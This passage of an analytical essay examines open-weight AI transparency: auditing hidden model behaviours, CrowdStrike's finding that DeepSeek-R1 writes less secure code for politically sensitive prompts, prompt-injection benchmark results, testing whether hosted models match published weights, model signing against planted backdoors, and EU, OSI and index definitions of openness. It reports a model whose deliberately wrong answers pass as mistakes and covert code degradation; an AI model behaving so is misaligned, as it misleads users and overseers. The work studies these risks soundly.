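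The two studies favour different methods because they examine different problems. A model that praises Anthropic's researchers will do so in plain text once someone finds the right prompt, so generating many prompts helps. But Cedar's wrong answers would have looked like innocent mistakes no matter how many an auditor read.

### An unplanned flaw in DeepSeek-R1

In the trials, the organisers could reveal the answer at the end, but nobody can do that for an ordinary released model such as DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China. The security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive. The OECD's incident monitor had listed the finding by September, in *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored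 Groups* (2025), and CrowdStrike published its methods in November.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added unrelated phrases, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They used 121 wordings per task and sent each prompt five times, which gave 30,250 responses per model. A second AI model then scored the code for security flaws. On 85 responses that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

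Without any extra phrase in the prompt, 19% of R1's programs had serious flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which slightly overstates the relative increase of 43% (8.2 percentage points). R1 wrote 250 programs for each wording, so 68 of the Tibet programs had serious flaws, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give.

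CrowdStrike compared some 120 wordings, so about six would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. It found significant effects for several related subjects, including Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, and chance is a less likely explanation for this pattern than for any single result. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and repeat the test.

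Because R1's weights are public, CrowdStrike could run the model directly, without any filters that DeepSeek's app and hosted service may have. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. It would often draft a detailed plan in its chain of thought and then reply only that it couldn't help. Direct access mattered most for interpreting these refusals, which had to come from the weights because there was no separate filter.

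CrowdStrike had the weights but says it lacks the information to determine why the code got worse. It suggests that DeepSeek may have added training to comply with Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". That training might have led R1 to associate certain groups with negative qualities, and the association might then have affected its code. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught the model to write insecure code.

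The explanation is plausible, but the experiment used only prompts and outputs. With DeepSeek's training data and checkpoints, outsiders could see whether the flaw appeared after political training. They could also test part of the explanation with the weights alone. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a direction in another DeepSeek model that controlled its loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party. If researchers found a similar direction in R1, they could suppress it, repeat the programming tasks and count the flaws.

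Later discussion has repeated the explanation more than it has tested it. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, quoted CrowdStrike's account and called concern about emergent misalignment in Chinese models justified. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal to encourage American open-weight releases, claims more broadly that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is. If that is right, the problem is not limited to R1, but its cause remains just as uncertain.

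### How much scrutiny open models get

CrowdStrike examined a famous model, but less famous ones may get much less attention, and developers don't always make up for this with their own testing. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, reviewed how 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 had been evaluated. The paper proposes four practices for proportional evaluation. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

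The practices are meant to address risks that come with releasing weights, which evaluators of closed models have had little reason to consider. For instance, evaluators may learn little about the modified versions people later use by testing the original model.

Che, Casper and colleagues argue in *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities* that testing with prompts alone can underestimate a model's worst possible behaviour. Even if 10,000 prompts produce nothing worse than a rude reply, the model may be capable of much worse. They therefore recommend that evaluators also tamper with the model, for instance by changing its activations or weights. Casper and colleagues, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer and say the field needs openness about methods and evaluations,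 "not just weights". Stephen Casper co-authored both papers and the RAND review, so the three shouldn't count as independent assessments.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with an evaluation designed for open weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might, and compared the results with other open and closed models. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine of them, and METR believes the company at least partly addressed all six that METR had marked as highly urgent. This was much closer scrutiny than most open models receive, but it depended on the developer's cooperation.

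The other 36 families in the RAND figure may still have been tested. The reviewers measured them against a standard they had just proposed, and a model can miss all four practices and still have been through many ordinary tests. Researchers do use published weights. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found in *The Use of Open Models in Research* that studies of closed models consisted almost entirely of prompting, while most studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed the weights. But researchers may use Llama simply because it is convenient for testing a new method, and learn very little about whether Llama is safe to deploy.

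Independent tests of behaviour are also becoming more common. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks from the start-up Gray Swan, and notes that most public data on safety comes from developers' own tests. One benchmark hides malicious instructions in content that a model processes. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This result would be useful to a company choosing a model, and Gray Swan could test the closed model the same way as the open one.

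### Whether the audited model is the one in use

Even a thorough audit of a published file may not apply to the model someone is using. CrowdStrike ran R1 without the filters that DeepSeek's own app might add. Other companies run open-weight models and sell access to them, often to customers who lack the equipment to run the models themselves. To save money, a company may quantize the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. The company may also fine-tune the model, watermark its output or get a setting wrong, but the customer sees only the model's name.

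Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a copy of the published weights, collects several replies from each, and compares them. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, two different replies prove nothing. The test asks whether replies from the two sources differ more than replies from the same source do:

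*D* = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p*′ are replies from the published weights, *q* and *q*′ are replies from the service, and E is the average over many pairs. The function *k* measures how similar two replies are by counting the positions where they have the same token or character.

Suppose a prompt asks for a colour. The published model answers "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, while the service answers "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10%. Here *k* is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't, so its average is the probability of a match. Two replies from the published model match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, two from the service match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and one from each matches with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. So *D* = 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the service used the published model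 unchanged, *D* would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

With only a few replies, *D* will rarely be exactly zero even for identical models. The tester can pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups and calculate *D* again. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone produces a value as large as the original.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test's median chance of detecting the change was 77.4%. It usually detected heavy quantization, watermarks and even brief fine-tuning, but often missed a mild reduction in numerical precision.

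They then tested 31 services from nine companies selling access to four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. All four of Perplexity's services failed, as did three of Amazon's four, while all of Microsoft's, Deepinfra's and Together's passed. Each test cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together, which the paper discloses.

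A failed test shows that something differs, but not what. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity could have swapped in another model, or it could have used a different sampling setting, since the replies were less varied than they should have been. Passing doesn't rule out a difference either. Together's services passed every test even though the company had said that it used quantization.

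The results are two years old, and companies may have changed their services since. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer well-known models. One provider's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own versions on both mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify that a provider is running the right model, because the test covers only the prompts tried.

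Open weights help customers here, because every company's Llama service can be compared with the same fixed file from Meta. GPT-5's weights are not public, so the researchers had to compare the third-party services with OpenAI's official one.

People who download a model can check its identity more directly. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, recommends that developers sign their models. In the format that NVIDIA describes, the signature covers a list of cryptographic hashes, one for every file, including the weights, settings and tokenizer. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one weight produces a different string.

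Checking a model's signed file hashes catches changes that ordinary tests could easily miss. Help Net Security reports an experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor by altering about 0.02% of a model's parameters. If an attacker made that change to a signed release, checking the signature would expose it immediately. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record a missing signature as an open risk and to keep watching the sites that distribute their models for changes. An auditor can use the same hashes to identify the files an audit covered, so a buyer can tell whether the results apply to their copy.

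A customer of a hosted service doesn't receive the model's files, so they have no hashes to compare. The provider could in principle supply a cryptographic proof that each answer came from the published weights, similar to the proofs Kroll and colleagues proposed for government decisions. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to produce such a proof for one prediction by a network with 68 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of gpt-oss-120b.

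## Laws, definitions and indexes that link openness to transparency

Publishing weights lets customers check which model they have. In the European Union, it also reduces what a developer must legally document, provided the licence is suitable. The legislators' reason, stated in the EU AI Act, was that such models count as transparent.

### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do a wide range of tasks. Its articles are binding, and the recitals before them give the legislators' reasons. Under *Recital 102*, a model with a free and open-source licence should count as having "high levels of transparency and openness" if its parameters and information on its architecture and use are all public.

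The legislators made the middle form of the claim true by definition. Anyone who publishes the listed items under the right licence has a transparent model in the recital's sense, whatever the model's size and even if nobody can follow its calculations.

Article 53 contains the exemption itself. Its first paragraph gives four duties to every provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the EU market. Its second paragraph lifts two of them for openly released models. Two other articles cover representatives and models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones:

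| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Qualifying open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the regulator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
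| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation has to describe how the provider trained and tested the model, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. Published weights supply only part of this information. Anyone can count the parameters in the file, but the file doesn't record how much energy the training used or how the developer chose and cleaned the data. The provider of an ordinary closed model must therefore have a written account of its training that the regulator can request, while the provider of an exempt open model may have none.

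The European Commission's *Recital 104* acknowledges that open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set" behind a model, or on how the developer complied with copyright law. The legislators therefore still require a training summary and a copyright policy. The summary contains much less information than the data, and it may not mention a particular book.

The same recital explains the exception for systemic risk. If a model presents such a risk, "the circumstance that the model is transparent" and openly licensed is not enough to excuse its provider from evaluating it and dealing with its risks. The legislators still call such a model transparent, but they evidently did not think that publishing a powerful model made these steps unnecessary.

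The exemption lifts only documentation duties, which require a provider to record what it did and what it measured. No provider, open or closed, has to explain how the weights turn an input into an output. A company can write complete technical documentation for a model whose internals nobody understands. It can also qualify for the exemption even if nobody understands how its model works.

The Act comes closer to requiring explanations in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that scores people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that the businesses using them can interpret the output. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls a separate open-source exception for AI systems "surprisingly limited". The exception does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited systems, or systems that interact directly with people. A bank that scores loan applicants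 with an open model can't meet the requirement by pointing to the published weights.

The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages developers of open-source AI components other than general-purpose models to write model cards and data sheets, which are standard descriptions of a model and its data. The legislators therefore did not always treat openness as a substitute for documentation.

### A provider that qualifies and one that does not

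On 18 July 2025 the Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the exemption applies only if the licence is free and open-source, the provider does not make money from the model, and the architecture, parameters and usage information are public.

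Suppose a company in Lyon trains a text model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the computing power this takes, which the guidelines also use, is

*C* ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

Suppose a company trains a text model using more than 10²³ operations but well below 10²⁵. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply, because the European Commission's guidelines treat a text model as general-purpose from about 10²³ operations. The Act presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵. The company puts the weights, a description of the architecture and instructions for use on Hugging Face for free under the Apache 2.0 licence, so the model qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption. The company can skip the technical documentation and the documents for other businesses, but it must publish a summary of the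 training content and have a copyright policy. It doesn't have to release its training code.

A second company trains an identical model and publishes the same files, but its licence requires businesses to pay for commercial use. The second company does not qualify for the exemption, so it must meet all four duties in Article 53, even though outsiders can learn as much from its files as from the first company's. The Commission also rules out licences that restrict use above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences contain such a limit, at 700 million monthly users.

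The Lyon company would also lose the exemption if it trained a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data. Training it would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the Act would presume that the model posed systemic risk, whatever its licence allowed.

These conditions make more sense as a way to encourage free sharing than as a test of how much outsiders can see. The legislators had that aim, since recital 102 begins by saying that open software and models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. A small developer that gives its model away has no revenue from it to pay for paperwork. That is a reasonable argument for the exemption, and it doesn't depend on the model being transparent.

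The exemption also affects modified copies. Under the guidelines, a business that trains someone else's model further may become a provider if it uses more than a third of the original computing power. For the Lyon model, the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so no provider will have to document the change in most of the modified versions that people share online.

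### What the Open Source Initiative requires

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit, has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. In October 2024 it published a definition of open-source AI, which is stricter than the European exemption about what a developer must release. It starts from four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. The developer has to provide what people need to exercise them:

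- The weights and other parameters. The OSI mentions checkpoints from important stages of training as something this might include.
- The complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data.
- Information about the training data, detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

Under the last requirement, a developer doesn't always have to share the data. It must list all data that is public or sold by a third party, and say where to get it. For data it can't share, the developer must describe where the data came from, what it covers, and how it was selected, labelled and filtered.

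By this standard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is not open source, because the release lacks the training code and OpenAI's one-line description of the data would not help anyone rebuild the model. The OSI tested existing models against its criteria while drafting the definition. Ai2's OLMo and the Pythia models were among those that passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) therefore treats "open weights" as a separate and lesser category. It still supports open models more generally. In *We Must Open the Frontier*, published in September 2026, the OSI joined the Open Forum for AI in backing calls for the United States to develop more of them.

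The freedom to study in the OSI's definition is a right to examine the system and to have the materials needed to do so. This is the weak form of the transparency claim, though the definition requires many more materials than most open-weight releases include. They must be enough for a skilled person to rebuild the system, which is a demanding test, but someone who rebuilt it might still not understand how it works. The rebuilt system might also give the same answers as the original by a different method, as the Clock and Pizza networks did.

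### The dispute over training data

Much of the argument over the definition is about whether it should require the training data itself. Schneier, who regards the data as the source code, argued that it should. In October 2024 the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to control their software, similarly said it could not call a machine-learning application free unless the training data and related scripts also respected users' freedoms. But it accepted that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold some data, such as medical records.

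One argument for requiring developers to release training data is that others could then check their claims about it. If a hospital trains a model on public medical articles and 100,000 private scans, the OSI's definition lets it describe the scans without sharing them. If the description wrongly says that the scans represent all age groups equally, a reader has no direct way to find out. A description would also do little to reveal a backdoor, because someone who had added poisoned examples to the data would be unlikely to list them.

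The other argument is about control. Removing a group of documents from a model completely means training it again without them, which requires the rest of the data. Fine-tuning the published weights may only hide what the model learned from them.

The OSI's main answer is that requiring all the data would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on freely shareable material. Privacy law prevents the hospital from publishing its scans. Copyright law in some countries allows a developer to train on a text but not to redistribute it, so the developer could train a model legally but be unable to release it as open source under such a rule. The OSI also points out that people can usefully modify a model without its original data, as they do when they fine-tune one.

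Meta, by contrast, objected to the OSI's definition by saying that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that older definitions did not fit such complex models. Meta had an interest in a looser definition because it had called its Llama models open source for years, and they would not meet the OSI's.

The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of source code. People who want to adjust a neural network usually change its weights, and people who want to rebuild it need the data and training code.

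The critics have the stronger case on questions about where a behaviour came from, because an outsider with only a description of the data has to trust the developer. But the OSI's position is easier to defend on whether the definition should require data that nobody may lawfully share, since the hospital still couldn't publish its scans if the definition required it.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers

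In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured how much companies disclose. They define transparency as public access to information and openness as public access to at least a model's weights, which lets them compare the two.

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Publishing the weights earns one point. Other points depend on whether the company discloses, for example, the size of its training data, how it pays the people who label data, or how often it enforces its rules for users.

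Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports on the indicators, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers independently scored every answer. They agreed on 89.4% of the scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Companies could contest their scores.

| Developer | Flagship model | Weights public? | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | 95 |
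| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | No | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | 14 |

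(The scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba follow from their joint average of 29 and the number of indicators on which they differ.)

In 2025, the five open-weight developers average 50.0 and the eight closed ones 34.9. The open group also did better in the two earlier editions. But most of the 2025 gap comes from IBM. Without it, the open developers' average falls to just under 39, and the gap shrinks from about 15 points to four. The median is lower for the open developers, at 32, than for the closed ones, at 37.

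Wan and colleagues conclude that openness goes together with transparency but is not sufficient for it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are probably the best known, all finished in the bottom half. Openness isn't necessary either, since Writer came second without publishing its flagship model's weights.

Open and closed developers also tend to disclose different things. This table compares those three with the two best-known closed developers, by the share of the indicators on each subject that they satisfied:

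| Subject | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model, such as size and architecture | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Properties of the training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Risks | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Measures in the model against those risks | 0% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 29% | 57% | 71% |

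The first row is expected, because publishing a model's weights nearly always reveals its size and structure. On training data, the open developers did only slightly better than the closed ones. Each of the three got one point out of five, for stating how much data it used. The closed developers disclosed much more about risks and how they address them, although outsiders can check less of it. Of the 13 companies, only IBM released code for both training and running its model. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise the model's abilities.

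Some of the differences in scores come from how the researchers collected the information. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they released facts outsiders could not have found. DeepSeek and Alibaba, unlike Meta, wrote no report, which may partly explain their low scores.

Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, although its flagship models had public weights in both years. Part of that fall may come from changes in the scoring, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new. But Meta also disclosed less. It published no technical report for Llama 4 and stopped disclosing details such as the stages of training.

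Nothing in the index measures interpretability. One indicator requires a detailed description of the architecture, and another requires the learning objectives at each stage of training, meaning the developer's chosen measures of success. None covers whether anyone can explain how the model reaches its outputs or what goals it has learned. IBM could have earned its score of 95 without ever studying a model's activations, because the score reflects how thoroughly it disclosed information. Its disclosures included an estimate that a Granite model cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data.

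No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early October. Wan and colleagues expected the next one to show more openness about training data, because the EU requires both open and closed developers to publish summaries of that data and, from August 2026, could penalise companies that break the rules.

### The American bill on open models

In the United States, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act uses "transparency" to mean something other than openness. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* records that the bill was introduced in the House of Representatives on 27 August 2026. Five days later it passed a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The full committee would consider it next, and there was no sign of a further vote by early October.

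The bill would have the Commerce Department look for barriers to using American open models and help companies overcome them. The department would also assess the security, accuracy, censorship and misuse safeguards of leading AI models from "foreign adversaries", and publish the results with a comparison to American open models. Evans, the bill's sponsor, says these public assessments are the part that would increase transparency.

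The information would therefore come from government tests, and publishing a model would not count as providing it. Several of the leading Chinese models already have public weights, so the department's staff could test them more easily by running them on their own computers. But Evans evidently thinks that someone still has to test them. American models qualify based on who develops and releases them, and the bill's summary lists no transparency requirement for them. Neither the summary nor the NTIA's 2024 report claims that people understand how open models work.
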